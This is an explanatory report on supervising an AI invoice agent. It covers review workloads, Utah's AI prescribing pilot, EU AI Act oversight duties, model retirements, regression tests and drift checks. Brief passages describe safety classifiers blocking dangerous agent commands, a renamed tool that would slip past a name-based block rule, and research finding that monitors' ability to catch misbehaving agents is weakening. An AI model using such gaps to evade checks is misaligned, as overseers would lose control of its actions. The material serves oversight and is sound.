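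For the invoice agent, the screen could show "40 ordered, 40 delivered, 40 billed", with each number linked to the document it comes from so that a clerk can check it. A paragraph explaining why the invoice matches would mostly give the clerk a reason to agree with the agent. People are also more likely to accept an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. For the riskiest cases, the clerk could therefore type the bank account number from the PDF before the software displays the agent's version.

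### What changes when an agent joins a team

Laboratory tests of error-finding leave out most of what people do at work. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied whole teams by randomly assigning 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write messages, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an advertisement.

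People working with an agent produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker than people working in human pairs. A human pair has two workers, so one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many advertisements as two people together. Independent raters judged the human-agent teams' text better and their images worse. When the researchers ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they received about five million views, those from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall. The agent made its images with DALL-E 3, an old model by 2026, so the gap in image quality may have narrowed since.

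The way people worked changed more than the results did. Those with an agent sent 56 percent more messages, mostly instructions and plans, and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text. Advertisements produced with more delegation had better text but were more alike. Ju and Aral measured quality rather than missed errors, so the study cannot show whether people who edited less also checked less.

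*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, on when a supervisor should step in. The experiment randomly assigned customer-service workers either to handle all chats themselves or to supervise an agent that took the suitable ones while they handled the rest. Workers maintained service quality when the agent referred a problem beyond its abilities, but they were less effective when it referred a chat because the customer was already frustrated. The result also depended on how early they stepped in and how much effort they made. A supplier who has asked the invoice agent about a late payment three times may be similarly frustrated, so the team should refer such cases after the first failed answer.

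### How much supervision happens in practice

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic's study of its coding agent, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. On the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These figures do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

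Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted 230 agent-written changes that public software projects accepted between May 7 and June 5, 2026, and found no human reviewer other than the change's author for 44.3 percent. The projects either belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's form of bookmark.

That definition can miss real supervision. When a programmer reads every line an agent wrote, the reading can count if the agent submits the change under its own account, but not if the programmer submits it under theirs, because the programmer is then the author. This may partly explain why the reviewed share was 78.3 percent for GitHub Copilot and 33.3 percent for Claude Code. Amplifying also gives no figure for changes that people wrote.

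*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the average project, 34.5 percent of agent-written changes and 30.5 percent of human-written changes went in with no human review. Most of the missing review therefore reflects existing habits. The larger difference was in who reviewed the changes. A second person usually joined the discussion of a human's change, while the person who had started the agent was most often the only one to examine its work.

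Agents also review each other's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71 percent of agent-written changes, slightly more than for human-written ones. But agents were the only reviewers for 58 percent of the reviewed agent-written changes, so a person left a recorded review on about 30 percent of all agent-written changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 accepted changes by hand and found no sign in 79 percent of them that a reviewer had asked for or made a correction. Some of that code presumably needed no correction, and a person can read code without leaving a comment.

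Companies describe closer supervision of their own agents. Wang and colleagues note that in *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68 percent of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The figure comes from developers' own reports, and nobody checked how carefully the person reviewed the agent's work.

### Graduated supervision in Utah's prescribing pilot

A company can start with heavy supervision and reduce it as evidence builds up. Since October 5, 2026, Utah has let an AI from the start-up Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments this way. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The AI scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills and must refer severe cases, pregnant patients and anyone under 18.

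HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients at each stage:

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Reviews each prescription afterwards, once a week |
| 3 | All later patients | Checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions, once a month |

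Utah's rules are stricter than this table suggests. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians independently review every prescription in the first stage. To move past this stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss no case that it should have stopped. If a patient is severely harmed, the pilot returns to full review.

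The first 100 patients can expose an AI that is often wrong. If the state applied the 95 percent threshold to those patients alone, an AI that truly agreed with physicians 90 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of passing, and one that agreed 92 percent of the time an 18 percent chance. Rare harms are harder to detect. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction that a physician would have foreseen, the chance of seeing such a case would be 10 percent among the first 100 patients and 39 percent among all 500.

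The monthly sample is even weaker at finding individual errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a 10 percent sample would have a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. A physician who recognised only 40 percent of the errors in the sample, about the rate at which the programmers fixed hidden defects, would have a 34 percent chance of finding one. By the time the physician found an error, the patient might have used the cream for weeks. This risk is tolerable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for heart drugs.

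Agreement rates also need careful interpretation. Utah ran an earlier pilot in which physicians checked prescription refills recommended by an AI from the company Doctronic. Human Progress reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. If the two judged independently, that figure could result from each agreeing only 83 percent of the time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

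The finance team could copy Utah's stages but should set its own numbers. Five hundred invoices is about one day's work for the invoice agent, so it could reach light supervision before the team had seen it work through a month-end or received a supplier's complaint. The team should require a minimum number of cases and a minimum time at each stage, perhaps two full months, and return to full review whenever the agent makes a serious mistake.

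### What European law requires of supervisors

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act set out human oversight duties for high-risk systems, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 concerns the provider, which has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
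- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

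Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

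The invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the deployer's duties are a sensible standard for it. A clerk with 500 approvals a day lacks the support and, in practice, the chance to override anything. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch, so a company could satisfy much of the wording with training records and a stop button while its reviewers miss most mistakes. The company would have better evidence that its oversight works if it planted errors and counted how many its reviewers caught.

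### Skills, blame and training for juniors

Utah's pilot also shows how a person can be responsible for work they do not control. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the state treats as the prescriber of record, but in the third stage that physician may never see nine out of ten prescriptions. The rule usefully gives patients someone to hold accountable, but it is fair to the physician only if the physician can also change the AI's limits or stop the AI.

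A clerk can end up in the same position. If the agent sends 500 payments a day for approval and one is fraudulent, the clerk's name will be beside it in the log. The company should treat a missed error first as a sign of a problem with the workload or the screen, and should hold the owner responsible for an oversight policy that nobody could follow carefully.

Reviewers may also become worse at the work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI, and one said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote everything. That is only an anecdote, but a finance team needs clerks who can still process invoices by hand when the agent is down.

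Juniors have a harder problem, because they may never learn the skill. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in a study of accountants by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, senior staff stepped in when an AI system's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its results even when the system had marked them as uncertain. This weakens any oversight policy that refers low-confidence cases to a reviewer, because the reviewer also has to act on the warning. MIT Sloan asks how firms should prepare for accountants who have never done the job without AI.

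The finance team could have juniors process 200 random invoices a month without seeing the agent's answers, then compare their answers with the agent's. At five minutes each, that would take about 17 hours, the same as checking a sample. It would train the juniors, keep them from anchoring on the agent's answers and show how often people and the agent disagree. A senior clerk would have to settle the disagreements, preferably with the junior in the room.

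### Where less review is better

Anthropic used its experiment to argue for fewer approvals. In its auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve everything. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0 percent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6 percent.

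Constant permission requests can also lead people to switch supervision off. Before the change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all such requests. Some of those users might have kept supervision on if it had interrupted them less.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let agents run longer, and its announcement gives no rate of false blocks for the experiment. The testers may have been unusually careless. But the general point does not depend on the exact figures. On average across 106 earlier experiments that Ju and Aral cite, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. A reviewer can add nothing, or make a good result worse by overruling it.

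When the finance team compares the cost of a review with the cost of an error, it also has to allow for the errors that clerks miss. Suppose each error costs $60, a review costs $3, and clerks catch 40 percent of errors. Reviewing a routine invoice with a 1 percent chance of being wrong saves 24 cents on average, which is less than the review costs. The average saving rises to $6 for doubtful invoices selected under the oversight policy, about a quarter of which might be wrong.

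The team could therefore let small payments to familiar suppliers go through with automatic checks and a monthly sample, which would give the clerks more time for doubtful payments. Large payments should still go to a person. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

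## When a changed agent must be tested again

The finance team's approval of its invoice agent can go out of date if the supplier replaces the model, a colleague edits the instructions, or the company starts buying from another country. The team needs to decide in advance which changes require new tests and have a way to notice unannounced changes.

### Changes that require new tests

Each version of the agent should have a number and a record of its model, instructions, tools, permissions and review threshold. Editing any of these creates a new version, which should not make unreviewed payments until it passes the relevant tests.

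| What changed | Example | Tests to repeat | Who should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier retires the current model | Full tasks, hostile inputs, shadow mode, and qualification on unseen invoices | The finance manager, clerks, security staff, auditor and insurer |
| Instructions | The price tolerance rises from 2 to 3 percent | Full tasks, with new cases on both sides of the limit, and qualification if the agent refers noticeably more or fewer invoices | The clerks and whoever maintains the scaffold |
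| Tools | The agent can now issue refunds | The tool by itself, full tasks that use it, hostile inputs and approval tests | Security staff, the permissions administrator and the insurer |
| Cases | The company buys a French subsidiary | Qualification on a sample of the French invoices | The finance manager, and the clerks who review these invoices until the agent qualifies |
| Other agents | A purchasing agent starts writing the orders | Both agents together, with mistakes planted in the orders | The owners of both agents |

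A new model needs the most tests, partly because the same review threshold may send clerks far more or far fewer invoices than before.

After a policy change, the team can replay past decisions, as Sure suggests. With a 3 percent tolerance, the agent should now pay an invoice it once referred for a 2.5 percent difference, but still refer the pump seals at 4 percent.

A supplier can also change tools the agent already has. On September 17, 2026, Google released a version of its Antigravity agent that renamed the built-in tool for writing files. The old version was due to shut down 18 days later. A customer's rule that blocked the tool by its old name would not have blocked it under the new name.

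Adding another agent can weaken a check even if the invoice agent stays the same. The team compares invoices with orders because different people normally write the two. If a purchasing agent copies a wrong price from the supplier's quote into the order, the invoice will match the order and the comparison won't catch the error.

### Fixed versions and retirement dates

A company that rents a model can usually choose a fixed version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. It should avoid general names because the supplier can point them at newer models, as happened with gemini-flash-latest in January and May 2026. But suppliers eventually retire fixed versions.

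| Supplier | Notice before retirement | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic's *Model deprecations* | At least 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Microsoft, which hosts models from several developers | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | They fail or go to a newer model, depending on the deployment |
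| Google | Varies by model | For some models, they go to a newer one |

Anthropic announced on November 23, 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, so a finance team using that model may have to test a replacement while closing its annual accounts. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 rather than six.

Automatic replacement is riskier than a failed request, because payments continue with a model nobody has tested. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash by October 8, eight weeks later. In September, Google said it would serve the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. By mid-November, it planned to reroute requests for two of them starting December 1, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

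Microsoft lets customers of its standard service choose to upgrade when a new default version appears, only when their current version is retired, or never. The finance team should choose "never" and put the retirement date in its calendar. In March 2026, Microsoft moved some regional deployments from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which had not been available on that type of deployment before. Customers who wanted to test GPT-5.1 before the move had to use another deployment type, which might process their invoices outside the region.

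*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as the supplier releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again. This makes sense if the supplier switches the model automatically. A company on a fixed version can keep using that version while testing the new one.

The company should also keep its instructions and test cases outside the supplier's products. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its service for storing reusable instructions and its tool for running tests.

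### What gets worse after an upgrade

A new model can have a higher average score and still do worse on some tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

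On a test of following instructions, the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points. Results got reliably better on about 11 percent of the questions but reliably worse on 8 percent. The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the average by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored small formatting differences. An accounting system may reject a payment because of formatting differences that a clerk might not care about.

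Xu and Wu used single questions rather than agent tasks. They chose benchmarks with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, so routine invoices would probably show fewer changes. The agent's confidence may not reveal which cases it now handles worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but not for harder mathematics or code.

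Agents that keep notes between tasks have another problem, because the new model has to work with the old one's notes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that performance can drop without any error message. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a Qwen model scored 22.1 points lower on travel planning when it took over a Gemma model's history. When the Gemma model took over the Qwen model's history instead, it scored 14.4 points higher. The finance team should therefore test a new model with a copy of the agent's actual notes about suppliers.

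### Testing and releasing a replacement

A regression test runs the same cases through the old and new versions to find what has become worse. The software company Verint had to run one when Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement, because it used the model in a system that handles 5.3 million customer-service chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) say in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that such replacements happen about once a year.

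Verint first excluded models that failed its checks on risk, cost and regional availability. It then rejected two OpenAI models that could not reliably produce the required output format, three models whose answers were not clearly better than the old model's, and one that was too slow. For most of the work, it chose the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the only one of five finalists available in every region it needed.

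Verint's best automatic grader accepted an estimated 38 percent of wrong answers on the company's own test questions. The researchers therefore had people grade a sample and allowed for the grader's errors when they compared models. They also rewrote the instructions for one of the new models, both by hand and automatically, but none of the rewrites was clearly better than the original.

Repeating every case many times is expensive. *AgentAssay* (2026) stops a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough for a pass or a fail, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. This cut the number of runs by 78 percent. The testers set the stopping rule in advance and the calculation allows for repeated looks at the results, so this is different from extending a test until the agent passes.

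A version that passes should first handle a small, random share of real invoices. Suppose about 1,600 invoices a week go through without review. If the new version handles 5 percent of them, or 80 a week, clerks can check them all in about seven hours. Over four weeks, they would expect to find about 10 errors at a 3 percent error rate and 19 at 6 percent. The trial should include a month-end, when unusual invoices are more common.

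### Changes behind an unchanged name

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour, or in the cases it receives, after the company has approved it. It can occur even when the version stays the same, because the supplier may alter the software, the chips or hidden instructions.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect such changes. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 rented models every hour for more than four months. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some suppliers report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers compared these values in an earlier and a later sample:

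S = average of |a − b| over the reported tokens

Here a and b are a token's average log probability in the two samples. The values fluctuate even if nothing has changed, so the test shuffles the samples many times to measure how large S gets by chance.

The researchers detected 0.8 to 2.2 changes per model per year at six of the providers. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 percent of the models available to them through one large gateway returned the values needed for these checks, and a detected change may have no effect on invoices.

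Other measurements are harder to interpret. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that answer length was stable for only 8 of 40 supposedly fixed models, but changes in what people asked may explain part of this. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but the experiment had only eight runs each time.

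Products built on the same model can also change separately. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports how Grok 4 rated a pseudoscientific text. Within two weeks, the average rating on Grok's website rose from 33 to 71, while the average from the version for software developers stayed at 25. A company should therefore test a model through the same service its agent uses.

### A weekly check for drift

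The finance team can detect harmful drift by checking results. It should not rely only on software that monitors the agent's actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a 2026 UK AI Security Institute study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

Suppose 3 percent of the agent's unreviewed results are wrong, and clerks check 200 at random each week. They would find six errors in an average week. Because the number varies by chance, the team sets the alarm at 14 errors. If the error rate stays at 3 percent, clerks would find 14 or more errors in 0.3 percent of weeks, which is about one false alarm every six years.

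If the error rate doubles to 6 percent, the clerks would find an average of 12 errors a week, and the alarm would sound in about 32 percent of weeks. Detection would take about three weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.32). With 1,600 unreviewed invoices a week, the agent would make about 150 extra errors in that time.

| Invoices checked per week | Alarm level | False alarms | Chance of an alarm each week at 6% errors | Average time to detection | Clerk time per week |
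|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | One in 6 years | 32% | 3.2 weeks | 17 hours |
| 200 | 12 | One a year | 54% | 1.8 weeks | 17 hours |
| 400 | 23 | One in 7 years | 61% | 1.6 weeks | 33 hours |

Lowering the alarm to 12 is the better choice unless a false alarm is very disruptive. It detects the change almost as quickly as doubling the sample, but adds one unnecessary investigation a year instead of 17 hours of work a week. Checking only 200 invoices a month, with the alarm at 14, would raise the average detection time to about three months. The quarterly retests behind an AIUC-1 certificate do not replace these checks.

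The calculation assumes that clerks recognise every error. If the error rate doubled and they caught only three-quarters of the errors, they would find about nine a week, and an alarm set at 14 errors a week would take about 14 weeks on average to go off. The team should therefore base the alarm threshold on the number of errors its clerks found when the agent was working normally.

The review rate can give an earlier warning without extra work. If it fell from 30 to 20 percent, clerks would receive about 90 invoices a day instead of 140, a much larger drop than chance would normally produce.

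### Recovering from a bad change

Suppose the team switches to a new model and the alarm sounds three weeks later. The finance manager should stop the agent from making unreviewed payments, and clerks should make urgent payments by hand. An engineer can run recent invoices through the old and new versions of the agent. If both do badly, the cause may be a change in the invoices, in which case going back to the old model would not help.

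If only the new version does badly, the team should restore the old one, along with the instructions, tools and review threshold it used. This works only while the old model is still available. A team that gets 60 days' notice of its withdrawal and switches after 30 has 30 days left to go back. A downloaded open-weight model has no such deadline.

Going back to the old version can break some cases that the new version handled well. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the old model's correct judgements, but returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8 percent of the new model's. After going back, the team should rerun its regression tests and send a clerk any kind of invoice that only the new version could handle.

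Restoring the old version does not correct the payments already made. In three weeks, about 4,800 invoices went through without review, and clerks checked 600 of them. Checking the other 4,200 would take about 350 hours and cost $12,600. If the errors have a common cause, such as treating credit notes as bills, searching the ledger may find most of them much faster. The team should correct wrong entries by adding new ones rather than deleting the originals, so an auditor can see what happened.

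The finance manager should tell the affected suppliers what went wrong and when they will receive any missing money. The company may need to ask for overpayments back, and should inform its auditor if the errors affect published accounts. It should also tell the agent's vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem. If the agent sent personal data to the wrong supplier, the company may also have to notify a regulator.

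The team should add the failed invoices to the regression tests. After correcting the new version, the team must qualify it again on a fresh set of unseen invoices.
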